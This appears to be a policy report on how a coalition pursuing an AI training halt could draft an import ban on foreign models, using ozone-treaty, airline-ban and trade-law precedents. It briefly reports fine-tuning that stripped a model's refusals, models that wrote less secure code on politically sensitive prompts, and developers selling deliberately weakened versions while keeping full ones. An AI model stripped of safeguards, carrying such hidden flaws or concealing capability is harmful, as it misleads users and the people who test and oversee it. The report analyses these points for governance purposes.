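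Member governments would also want to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version, the company refused. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote that the redacted material could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

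Anthropic's reason deserves some weight here, because a coalition trying to stop AI research shouldn't publish the best training methods. But it only justifies keeping the material from the public. Nuclear inspectors routinely see secrets they don't publish. A halt statute could require the developer to show everything to the inspectorate and let a few cleared officials from member governments review the evidence.

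METR may disclose that a company has redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A halt inspectorate should have both rights. METR has also shown that an outside reviewer with good access can usefully disagree with a developer. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Developers under a halt would have a strong incentive to interpret such thresholds in their own favor.

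### Compliant outsiders under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined. But the original wording of Article 4(8) lets parties permit imports from such a country if a meeting of the parties determines that the country is "in full compliance with Article 2 and this Article" and the country has submitted data to prove it (reprinted in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989).

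Article 2 contains the limits on the chemicals, so an exempt non-party has to make the same cuts as the parties. "This Article" is the trade ban, so the non-party must also refuse to trade with non-parties that don't comply. Without that condition, an exempt country could have passed on chemicals from countries that don't comply. An AI exemption needs an equivalent condition that bars a certified developer from reselling an uncertified developer's models or sharing its own training methods with that developer.

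The parties applied the exception to Colombia in a 1992 decision, listed in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*. Other non-parties could qualify by declaring full compliance and submitting data by 31 March 1993, according to an official memo from the Global Atmosphere Division at the time. A small committee of parties reviewed the data. Colombia joined the Protocol in 1993, so at least in its case the exemption didn't become a permanent substitute for membership.

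Article 4(8) exempts states, which is a difficulty for a drafter who wants to exempt companies. A chemical firm that kept to the limits could not apply for an exemption if its country ignored them. The evidence was also national, consisting of a country's production, imports and exports, which a government can count. A company would have no comparable way to prove that nobody in its country was training a forbidden model. Article 4(8) is therefore a good model for exempting a country like Taiwan, which might follow the halt's rules and admit inspectors without signing. It offers much less support for certifying one company in a country that does neither.

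The Protocol also offers a model for limits that change. Under Article 4(9) of the text published by UNEP, a country counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it hasn't accepted. Compute limits will probably have to fall as training methods improve. Under a similar clause, a developer that obeyed only the old limit would lose its certificate after the coalition adopted a lower one.

### The EU's list of banned airlines

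The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) established a common list of airlines that may not fly in the EU because they are unsafe. The criteria cover both the airline and the national authority that supervises it. EUbusiness explains that serious deficiencies in either can put one airline, or every airline in a country, on the list.

In June 2026 the EU's air safety list barred 154 airlines. Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* reported that 126 of them were barred because authorities in their 16 home countries supervised safety badly. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* reported that that month's update added one Algerian airline and removed every Kyrgyz one after Kyrgyzstan improved its supervision.

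The EU can trust most foreign airlines because nearly every country has an aviation authority that inspects them to international standards. It bans all of a country's airlines when that authority is too weak for its certificates to be reliable. In a halt, no non-member state has an authority enforcing the limits, so all of them start in the same position as the 16 countries the EU bans. The relevant question is whether one company can be exempted from a ban on its country.

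A ban on a country can exempt individual companies. For several years the EU's list of banned airlines covered every airline certified in Angola except two, the national carrier TAAG and the helicopter operator Heli Malongo. The EU readmitted TAAG in stages, letting it fly to Portugal again in 2009 with certain aircraft under strict conditions, and lifting the remaining restrictions only a decade later. A halt coalition could likewise admit a newly certified developer's smaller models first, and its stronger ones after a year or two of clean inspections.

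TAAG had two kinds of help in returning that an AI developer might lack. Angola's aviation authority worked with the EU and supervised the airline more closely, so the exception didn't rest only on the company's word. Inspectors can also examine an aircraft whenever it lands in Europe, but a foreign AI model can be used there while the data centre that trained it stays abroad.

Barred airlines may still sell flights if they hire an approved airline's aircraft and crew. Similarly, an uncertified company could sell a product that ran entirely on a certified developer's model. That seems harmless, provided the certified developer runs the model itself and doesn't hand over the weights. It would also exempt from the ban many foreign software firms that use other developers' models and don't train large ones themselves.

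The EU's procedure for banning airlines is also worth borrowing. Before imposing a ban, the European Commission tells the airline the essential facts behind it, either directly or through the airline's national authority. A committee of experts normally meets two or three times a year to review possible changes. Decisions about AI would need to be faster, but a developer should still be able to see the evidence and respond to it.

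### Shrimp, turtles and trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a country from treating one member's exports worse than another's. A ban on AI from every country outside the halt would do that, so the coalition would need an exception. The best-known ruling on such exceptions concerns shrimp nets that drown sea turtles.

A 1989 US law banned shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting turtles. In practice, certification required fishing boats to use turtle excluder devices, grids that let turtles escape from the net. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In October 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that the law's aim, conserving an exhaustible natural resource, could justify a trade restriction, but it ruled against the United States because of how it had applied the law.

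One of the Appellate Body's reasons was that the United States turned away shrimp caught with the required devices if they came from the waters of an uncertified country. The Body found this "difficult to reconcile with the declared policy objective" of protecting turtles. A coalition that barred a developer under full halt inspection only because the developer's government had not signed would be open to the same criticism. The coalition could answer that it wanted to put pressure on the government, but that is hard to present as a safety measure.

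The Appellate Body also criticised the United States for negotiating seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained. The United States had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but Asian ones only about four months, and had refused applications without a hearing or written reasons.

The United States kept the law but changed how it applied it. Foreign programmes now had to be comparable in effectiveness to the American one, but no longer essentially the same. Boats using the devices could export, shipment by shipment, even if their country was uncertified. The United States also opened talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised rules and lost in October 2001. The Appellate Body required serious efforts to negotiate an agreement but didn't require the United States to reach one, since that requirement would have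 given any one country a veto.

The exception for individual shipments is the closest trade precedent for certifying developers, but it still needs some help from the state. An official of the country where the boats fish has to sign the export form to confirm which type of net a boat used, which the government can easily learn. Confirming that a laboratory has no secret training run would take much more work, and a government outside the halt might lie about it.

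Unlike shrimp, a hosted AI model is probably a service rather than a good, so the separate rules of the General Agreement on Trade in Services would apply. Whether they also cover a downloaded weight file is unsettled. The agreement also forbids discrimination between countries, but many of its other obligations depend on which services each country has promised to open. Its exceptions include measures necessary to protect human life or public order, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions prevail. They don't include conserving natural resources, so a halt coalition would have to base its case on danger to human life.

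In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could ban online gambling from abroad to protect public morals and order, but found a problem with a law that appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A halt coalition would similarly have to hold its own developers to the limits it set for foreign ones. A member state that barred foreign models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP while letting a domestic developer train one would have a very weak case.

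In the other dispute, decided in 2016, Panama challenged Argentine measures against countries that didn't share tax information. The Appellate Body overturned the finding of discrimination because the panel had not properly established that the services from the two groups of countries were alike. By the same reasoning, a coalition could argue that an inspected developer and an uninspected one are not alike. The panel had also faulted Argentina for giving the favourable label to countries that had only begun negotiations. A coalition would be open to the same criticism if it exempted a friendly government's companies because that government had promised to negotiate, while making other companies wait for inspectors.

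A government could instead invoke national security. The services agreement allows a country to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself when this exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over goods in transit that involved the same wording. It held that an emergency, such as armed conflict or a serious crisis between states, must objectively exist.

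A race to build superintelligence might qualify as an emergency, particularly if member states had declared it a threat to human survival. That argument is harder to make against a friendly democracy that trains only modest models and hasn't joined them. Another clause covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security, so a Security Council resolution would make the ban much easier to defend legally. A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the Council's five permanent members. Middle powers seeking a resolution without them could expect a veto.

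Trade law may not stop a determined coalition. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and several governments have since blocked rulings against them by appealing to it even though it can't hear the case. A country harmed by the ban could still retaliate with tariffs. Middle powers depend on trade more than superpowers do, so they would benefit most from a ban they could defend, and an exemption based on conduct makes a ban much easier to defend.

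### When the government doesn't cooperate

A company's promise does not bind its government, which can order the company to resume training, seize its machines or forbid it to tell the inspectors. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers shows how quickly a company complies with its own government. Officials rejected Kaspersky's offers of reform for a similar reason.

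Letting the certificate lapse when inspectors notice a violation protects the market but may do little for the halt. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the smallest forbidden model, in about three days. A government could expel the inspectors and have such a model that same week. A much larger run would take longer and give other countries more time to respond.

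Still, that government could do the same with an uncertified developer, whose chips nobody would be monitoring. The exemption makes things worse only if it helps the developer acquire more chips or makes the coalition less vigilant. A certificate should therefore give the developer only the right to sell AI. MIRI's presumption against selling chips to non-members would still apply, unless the developer kept those chips in a member state. A missed inspection should suspend the certificate automatically, without proof of a breach, because a developer under a secrecy order can't explain why it turned inspectors away.

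A developer is more likely to cheat by moving the work elsewhere than by openly abandoning the agreement. The certified company could keep selling its old model while its best researchers leave for a new firm or a state laboratory that has not signed the agreement. Training can also take place far from head office, and Washington alleges that Moonshot used computing clusters in Thailand. Binding the whole corporate group would cover subsidiaries, and the Montreal rule against trading with non-compliers would stop a company from licensing its methods to an outsider, but neither would prevent researchers from changing jobs.

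Inspectors can at least see when researchers leave a certified developer. The certificate could require the developer to report transfers of chips, weights and senior research staff, and could allow suspension if a large part of a team moves to an organisation that refuses inspection. The developer might be innocent, since a state laboratory may have forced its researchers to move. Suspending it would then be unfair to the company but probably right for the halt, because the certificate would no longer be good evidence of where the dangerous work is happening. The coalition would still have only its chip controls to use against the state laboratory.

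The exemption also lets a country stay outside the agreement while its companies keep selling into the market. If every important exporter in the country has a certificate, its government loses one of the main reasons to join. It can keep a secret programme, refuse to pay for inspections and still tax its companies' sales. This is a serious defect if the ban is meant to press governments into the agreement, and it gets worse as more companies earn certificates.

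The ozone treaty's parties faced a similar problem in 2003, when some countries had not accepted new controls on trade in one group of chemicals. The parties gave them temporary relief if they certified compliance, supplied data and declared that they intended to ratify. A halt coalition could ask governments for less than ratification. It could issue each developer a two-year certificate, which would give the company enough time to prove itself, and renew it only if the home government had given inspectors a legal right to enter the company's sites and protected employees who spoke to them. A government that wanted its companies to keep their customers would have to meet these conditions, and inspectors would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. Developers whose governments refused could keep their certificates only by moving their large clusters and core research staff to a member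 state.

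## Choosing the banned acts and sparing ordinary software

A scope test determines which models a ban covers, but the statute must also specify what people may not do with them. A law against selling access to Kimi K3 would bind fairly few companies, but one against selling anything made with the model's help would bind nearly every business in the coalition, including many that have never heard of it.

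### Five acts, from narrow to wide

The two halt proposals mention only AI services, so they seem to cover the first act in this table. A drafter could ban later acts too, but each addition would bind more people, who know less about the models they are using.

| Banned act | Who must obey | What they can know | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a hosted service from abroad | The foreign provider, and local firms that carry its traffic or payments | The provider knows the model; the local firms know only the provider | Test purchases, payment records, app-store listings |
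| Hosting foreign weights | Cloud companies and model repositories | Which models they offer, but often not what customers load onto rented machines | Catalogues, contracts, file fingerprints, bills |
| Downloading foreign weights | Everyone | The name on the file, which may hide its origin | Repository logs, or a copy found by searching a computer |
| Building a foreign model into a product | Manufacturers and software firms | Their own choice of model, but only what suppliers tell them about bought-in parts | Engineering records, component lists, cloud bills |
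| Selling goods or code made with a foreign model's help | Every seller | Little about the tools that staff and suppliers used | Usually nothing in the product itself |

An official can check a hosted service by buying a subscription. If the provider has no office in the coalition, app stores, payment companies and network operators have to enforce the ban. They can't see which model runs behind a website, so the authority would have to give them a list of services to block. Individuals could still reach those services through a virtual private network, but few companies would depend on a supplier they couldn't legally pay.

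Hosting covers several kinds of business. A cloud company that offers a foreign model in its own catalogue knows what it is selling. One that rents out bare machines knows what hardware a customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer has loaded. A repository such as Hugging Face can check its files against the fingerprints of known models, though it would miss altered versions. The statute could hold a cloud company strictly liable for the models in its own catalogue. It should require less for rented machines, perhaps a declaration from large customers and prompt action once the authority reports a breach.

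A ban on downloading would bind students and hobbyists as well as companies, and many of them would break it without knowing, because a derivative model can carry a new name. A repository inside the coalition keeps logs, but a copy can also come from a repository abroad or a colleague's drive. Once copied, the model can run offline, so an inspector would have to search the machine to find it. Chinese military planners want to run models offline too. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of their projects required an isolated network to run the models of four Chinese developers.

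A ban on building a foreign model into a product is reasonably enforceable against the company that does it, because the company chose the model itself and has engineering records of that choice. The ban is harder to apply to the company's customers, who may resell the product inside another one. The drafter also has to decide whether "product" includes a service that runs on the company's own servers, and whether it includes tools that only employees use.

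The last act is the hardest to police. If a programmer asks a foreign model for a function, edits it and ships it in an accounting program, nothing in the finished code reliably shows that the model was used.

### Published weights and the companies that host them

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected. They can be downloaded in about three and a half hours on a gigabit connection and fit on one two-terabyte drive. If Moonshot deleted the original, every existing copy would still work, because the model runs without contacting its developer. For the same reason, Moonshot can't force an improved safeguard onto copies that other people hold.

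Anyone who holds a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports a November finding by two House committees that further training, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

Running Kimi K3 at full size takes far more equipment than storing it, and more chips than MIRI's draft would leave in private hands. Most people who want to use the full model therefore rent it from a company that has the chips. These hosting companies are the natural targets of a ban because they are few, they have registered offices and billing records, and a fine or the loss of a licence would hurt them.

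Repositories are another bottleneck. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. One company could therefore affect a large share of new copies by removing listed files. The removal would affect a smaller share of actual use, because automated systems can fetch the same file many times and one copy can serve a whole company.

Moonshot also targeted hosts when it wanted to be paid. The licence for its earlier model, Kimi K2, required very little. Willison (2026) quotes a clause requiring companies to display the name "Kimi K2" if their product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Kimi K3's licence requires large sellers of access to sign a separate agreement, in a clause that also covers their affiliates. Interconnected calls the clause's $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" because almost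 every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The clause doesn't apply to people who download the model and run it for their own purposes, and Moonshot could hardly have collected from all of them anyway.

A drafter could reuse this arrangement. If a large cloud company offers Kimi K3, it should have a contract with Moonshot, which an official can ask to see and which probably involves payments that a government can block. The affiliate wording is also worth copying, since a cloud company could otherwise offer the banned models through a small subsidiary.

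Hosts already pass conditions on to their customers. Databricks, an American company that sells data and AI services, forbids customers from using Moonshot's Kimi models or their outputs to build competing AI, and from removing Moonshot's notices. It could add a government's conditions to these terms. Customers might ignore them, but the host could then close their accounts, whereas nobody can cut off a person who has a private copy of the model.

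Criminals will still use private copies or rent machines outside the coalition. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite public reports of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on hosting in Seoul would probably not have stopped this. Such a ban can reduce ordinary commercial use, but the coalition would have to rely on chip controls and better defences against criminals.

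### What three American companies were running

The House committees' investigation gives the best public evidence of how companies use foreign weights. It covered Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Its figures come mostly from the companies' own answers.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

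DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base.

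A ban on selling foreign hosted services would have missed all of this. Airbnb and DoorDash had no agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, and Anysphere sells Composer 2 under its own name. As IANS notes, spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. A customs authority would find almost no such imports in trade statistics.

A ban on hosting would reach Airbnb through the American provider whose machines it uses, but only if the provider knows what is running on them. A ban on building foreign models into products would reach Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash directly. Anysphere's engineers knew where their base model came from, and DoorDash was able to count the model families it used when Congress asked.

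A bank that bought Cursor from Anysphere could not tell from the product's name that it used a Moonshot model, so the statute should penalise customers only if they knew or had been told. The committees' proposed AI bill of materials would give them that information. A ban on selling code made with a foreign model's help would also cover everything that programmers wrote with Composer 2, including software they finished before anyone outside Anysphere knew about the base model.

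The committees picked these companies as illustrations, so the three cases can't show how common such use is. DoorDash's six-month figure is one company's estimate, given to politicians who were considering restrictions. A company in that position might exaggerate the difficulty to avoid a ban, or play it down to seem less dependent on China.

### Products containing a chemical, and products made with it

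Parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same distinction. Refrigerators and aerosol cans contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. Factories also used CFCs to clean electronic parts and flash-freeze food, but those finished goods contained none. UNEP's *Article 4* has separate rules for the chemicals, for products containing them and for products made with them.

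The parties banned imports of the second group from non-parties by listing products that a customs officer could recognise. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives the six categories: vehicle air conditioning, refrigeration and heat-pump equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, an ingredient of plastic foam. The list entered into force in May 1992, and parties that hadn't objected to it had a year to impose the ban.

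The Protocol required the parties to decide by January 1994 whether a ban on goods merely made with CFCs was feasible. Their expert panel advised against a ban in July 1993. According to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993), solvents left little or no detectable residue on the parts they cleaned. Governments had no agreed test for any traces that did remain, and no agreed amount that would prove a product was "made with" the chemical. Testing could also destroy the product.

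Choosing what to test was just as difficult. Almost any traded product might have had a component made with a controlled substance, so customs officers could not use product codes to narrow their search. Inspectors could have visited factories instead, but only if the exporters and their governments cooperated.

The panel also doubted that a ban would put much more pressure on countries to join, because nearly all the major manufacturers of these products were in countries that had already ratified. The parties accepted the advice. UNEP's *Decision V/17*, adopted in 1993, states that it is not feasible "at this stage" to ban or restrict such products and asks the panel to review the matter regularly. OECD's account adds that detecting the tiny amounts used in each product would have cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified.

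A model inside a product is like the CFC in a refrigerator. An inspector with access to the maker's servers can find the file and count its parameters. Code written with a model's help is more like a circuit board cleaned with CFC solvent, and most of the panel's objections apply to it. There is no agreed test for whether a machine wrote a piece of code, and no agreed share of machine-written lines that would make a program "made with" AI. A large share of commercial software probably already contains some machine-written code.

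One of the panel's reasons doesn't apply to a coalition of middle powers. Most of the world's AI industry would be outside the coalition, so a ban on products made with foreign AI could in theory exert a lot of pressure. But that wouldn't make the ban any easier to enforce.

The panel later considered using records instead of chemical tests to detect the use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that leaves extra bromide in crops. Natural bromide levels vary so much that a high reading proves little, so the panel's report, TEAP (1997), suggested certificates from shippers, field inspections and controlled sales records. The parties didn't pursue trade measures on that basis. For AI, the closest thing to a sales record is a customer's account with a host. It can prove that a software firm had access to a banned model, but not which lines of code the model wrote. A firm running downloaded weights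 would have no such account.

In the United States, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone; Labeling* (1993), a rule from the federal Environmental Protection Agency, required warning labels from May 1993 on products manufactured with CFCs and similar chemicals. The agency's original proposal left out uses in which the chemical never touched the product, such as cooling the warehouse where farmers stored vegetables. It also let a manufacturer rely on a reasonable belief that an unlabelled component was clean, without investigating every supplier.

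Both ideas would work for AI. A disclosure rule could cover a model that wrote part of a program but not one that drafted the company's emails. A firm that received a component list with no foreign model on it could rely on the list unless it had reason to doubt it. The supplier would then commit the offence if the list was false.

EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) went further and prohibited sales of a few nonessential products "containing or produced with CFCs". A halt coalition might likewise ban a short list of products made with foreign AI. The obvious candidate is a new model distilled from a barred one. Its developer should have training records, which domestic inspectors can already demand under the halt.

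### Software that the car rule leaves out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule for connected cars shows how a statute can use definitions to spare ordinary software. The rule covers software that runs on a vehicle system's main processors and directly enables communication or automated driving. It excludes firmware, meaning software written for a particular device mainly to control, configure and communicate with it. Without that exclusion, carmakers would have had to trace the small programs inside thousands of chips they buy from suppliers.

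An import ban needs a similar exemption for the neural network that focuses a camera or cancels noise in headphones. Copying the wording would be risky, though, because it depends on the software's main purpose. A developer could describe a large general-purpose model inside a robot as software for controlling hardware, which would be partly true. Exempting only models below a set number of parameters would close this gap.

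The rule also does not cover open-source software if anyone may read, change and redistribute the complete source code. This exclusion ends once a company modifies the code for proprietary use without sharing the result.

Applied to AI, an exclusion for anything called open source would defeat most of the ban, because it would admit Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the best Chinese models generally. Under the condition about modification, Airbnb's customised Qwen would be banned, while a competitor using Qwen exactly as Alibaba published it would be exempt, even though the published version is no safer.

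People can read source code to look for a hidden flaw, but they can't find one by reading a model's billions of parameters. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite independent researchers who found such a flaw in some Chinese models, which wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The exclusion makes sense for software that contains no trained parameters. Engineers in many countries contribute to the free programs that load, train and run models. A statute that covered only trained parameters and services based on them would exclude those programs. The halt's limits on research would still apply to a program that made training much cheaper.

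### Exemptions and time limits

Besides definitions, the drafter has five tools for reducing the harm a ban causes. The scope test largely determines which ones the statute needs.

| Tool | Country of origin | Compute line | Capability line | Verified obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for narrow systems | Essential | Needed if the law presumes that undeclared models are above the line | Saves pointless tests | Essential, since small developers won't apply for certificates |
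| Minimum-content rule | Useful | Unnecessary if a derivative inherits its parent's compute | Harmful | Useful |
| Research licence | Useful | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Security-response exception | Needed | Needed | Needed, with tighter conditions | Needed |
| Wind-down period | Months | Months, whenever the line falls | Short or none | Months, unless inspectors suspect forbidden training |

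A narrow system does one job that its maker has fixed. The exemption has to depend on the model as well as the job, because a narrow product can contain a general-purpose model. Airbnb's summariser only writes summaries, but it is a version of Qwen, and anyone who controls the server could use it for other tasks. A reasonable rule would exempt a foreign model automatically if it has fewer than 100 million parameters and users can't give it new tasks. The network in a typical medical scanner would probably qualify. The authority could consider case by case larger single-purpose models, such as those for weather forecasting.

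TEAP, the Montreal Protocol's technical and economic panel, preferred deciding exemptions case by case to listing uses. A list of permitted uses would leave out some that deserved an exemption, and a list of prohibited uses would allow some that already had substitutes. Case-by-case decisions would work for general-purpose models, which are few, but would be unworkable for small models, because the authority would receive thousands of applications for products such as spam filters.

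Automatic exemptions can grow, however. The Protocol exempted methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment. TEAP estimated that this exemption covered more than 18% of world use in 1992, and the quantity was rising. Equipment could have cut most of the emissions from these treatments, but users had little incentive to install it because they were fully exempt. A halt statute's exemption for narrow systems should expire on a set date, so that the coalition has to check what developers have started to sell under it.

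Minimum-content rules exempt products that contain only a little banned content. American export controls, for example, exempt many foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of their value. Measuring by value doesn't work for open weights, because a free file makes up 0% of any product's value. DoorDash's internal $5,000 threshold is more promising, because the cost of running a model gives some idea of how much a company relies on it. At $3 per chip-hour, $5,000 pays for one H100 for about ten weeks.

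That would be a sensible floor for a ban meant to exert pressure or protect member firms, because it would spare small experiments, but it would be a mistake for a safety ban. AISI's simulated corporate attack cost about $46 per run with GLM-5.2, so a user could attempt it a hundred times and stay below the floor. EPA proposed no minimum amount in its labelling rule because small individual uses of CFCs added up to a large total.

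Research licences matter most under a capability line, because the authority's testers need copies of the models it bars. Universities and security companies will also want them, and domestic bills such as the No Adversarial AI Act already allow exceptions for research and testing. A starting point is the Protocol's test for essential uses, which required a use to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and to have no acceptable substitute. Users also had to keep the use to a minimum and look for alternatives. A licence for a barred model could also specify where the weights are kept and when they must be deleted. It should forbid using the model for AI research or training another model on its outputs, since otherwise the licence would undermine the halt.

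Security teams need faster decisions than a licensing office can make. By the time Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, the intruder had stolen cloud credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company had more than 17,000 logs to analyse, Fortune (2026) reports. A ban on Chinese models with no exception would have forced it to break the law or find another tool during an emergency.

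The Montreal parties let their secretariat approve emergency uses after consulting the panel, and confirmed the decision later. Even that would be too slow for a company under attack, so the statute should let a defender act first and report within a few days. Reporting wouldn't be much of a burden, since Hugging Face had already reported its incident to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

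Defenders also need the model before the attack, because downloading and setting up hundreds of gigabytes takes time. The authority could register incident-response teams and let them keep approved copies on machines they control. The Protocol's treatment of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, is a useful precedent. In 1993 the experts rejected every request to produce more halon in 1994, because existing stocks were large enough for essential uses. A coalition could similarly store already public models for its defenders and still refuse newer, more capable ones. The conditions should be tighter under a capability line, because a model that can analyse an attack can often help carry one out. Member states could also reduce the need for the exception by requiring their own developers to give registered defenders models that don't refuse defensive work.

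Wind-down periods give users time to replace a model. When the Bureau banned Kaspersky's software in June 2024, it stopped new sales after a month and updates after about 100 days. The car rule allows more time and spares older software. Carmakers may keep using code written before 17 March 2026 as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or changes it afterwards.

DoorDash's answers suggest two deadlines for AI. Companies could have 30 days to replace models that are easy to replace, and six months for a model embedded in a larger system if they can show why they need it. They should not be allowed to start new uses in the meantime. Replacements may be worse or cost more, because the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the House committees cited, behind six Chinese models.

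Some products will still be in use after any deadline. The EPA later amended its ban on nonessential CFC products, in a rule also called *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, to exempt certain replacement parts that were in stock before 16 April 1992 and fitted particular products that manufacturers no longer made. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner would need the same relief if the scanner's foreign software were too large for the narrow-system exemption.

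How long a wind-down can safely last depends on why the ban covers the model. If the developer's government hasn't joined, Airbnb can use the model for customer service for six more months without harming the halt, and the government may join before the deadline. Customers of a developer whose certificate has lapsed also deserve some time, since their supplier was legal when they signed. But if a model fails a test for autonomous AI research, six months is long enough for a user to do the damage the ban is meant to prevent. Hosts should cut off access to that model at once, and the authority can help customers move to another one afterwards.

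## How each scope changes what outside developers do

A halt coalition can only change what a foreign developer earns by no longer training larger models, since it can't order the developer to stop. How much the developer earns by stopping depends heavily on the scope test.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a developer in a non-member state earns $3 billion a year in member markets. Halting under inspection would cost it $2 billion a year, because customers elsewhere would leave for rivals that kept improving. Halting would also have a 5% chance of bringing its government into the agreement. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

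The table gives annual payoffs in billions of dollars. Zero means that the developer sells nothing in member states and trains whatever it likes.

| Scope test | Payoff if it halts | Payoff if it keeps training | Choice | Choice if halting costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 0.15 − 2 = −1.85 | 0 | Keeps training | Keeps training |
| Compute or capability line on each product | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 | Keeps training | Keeps training |
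| Developer's verified obligations | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 | Halts | Keeps training |

Under a country ban, halting would cost the developer $2 billion and reopen a $3 billion market only if its government joined. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected gain is $0.15 billion. The developer would need a better than two-in-three chance of persuading its government for halting to pay. Under a threshold applied to each product, the developer sells a smaller model in member states and keeps training larger ones at home, so halting would cost the same $2 billion and bring in no extra sales. Only the developer-based test makes the whole $3 billion depend on halting.

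If halting costs a developer $10 billion, it won't halt under any scope, because the market it would keep by halting is worth only $3 billion. The leading developers are the most likely to be in this position. As MIRI points out, firms outside the coalition stand to make huge profits if they get close to superintelligence, and they would not have to pay for the damage if it went wrong.

A developer that trains only small models gives up almost nothing by promising not to train large ones, so it would apply for a certificate straight away. The first certificates would therefore go to the developers that matter least to the halt, and the coalition shouldn't judge the scheme by how many it issues. Binding these developers to that promise is still useful, since some of them might otherwise catch up with the leaders.

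Access to a larger coalition's markets would be worth more. If the developer's sales are proportional to national output and members produce a fifth of world output, $3 billion in sales to members implies $15 billion worldwide. Members would have to produce two-thirds of world output for access to be worth $10 billion, although the cost of halting would also fall as fewer customers remained outside. Chip controls reduce that cost more directly, because a developer that can't buy the chips for a larger model loses little by promising not to train one. For the leading developers, the coalition's export controls therefore probably matter more than the scope of its import ban.

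### Why a line on products doesn't reward a halt

The comparison generously assumes that the smaller model earns $3 billion. If it earns half that, the developer makes $1.5 billion by carrying on and loses $0.5 billion by halting, so the gap is still $2 billion. A stricter line doesn't narrow the gap, because it cuts sales equally for developers that have halted and those that haven't.

The real gap would probably be wider. A developer that keeps training large models can use them to help train small ones, so its legal products may be better than those of a competitor that has stopped training large ones.

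A product line might still discourage some training by making large models less profitable, which can stop a project that was barely worth doing. Suppose a new model would cost $4 billion to build and add $5 billion to the developer's sales, including $1.5 billion from member states. With those states closed to it, the model would add $3.5 billion, less than it cost to build, and a developer interested only in sales would cancel it.

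But a developer doesn't have to sell a large model to benefit from it. It can use the model in its own laboratory to automate research, which is the use a halt most needs to prevent. Under a capability line, the developer could likewise sell a version trained to be poor at AI research and keep the full version for its own staff. Testers who examined the version on sale would correctly find that it was below the line.

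A ban that applies to particular products therefore gives a developer a reason to halt only if the statute also considers what else the developer trains. The same is true of the exemption for small models. If the developer could earn $1.5 billion from exempt products without any inspection, a certificate would add only the other $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost of halting. Once exempt products earned more than $1 billion, the developer would no longer have a reason to halt. The drafter could avoid this by limiting the exemption to developers that train no large models, but someone would then have to find out which developers qualify.

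### Nvidia's chips for China

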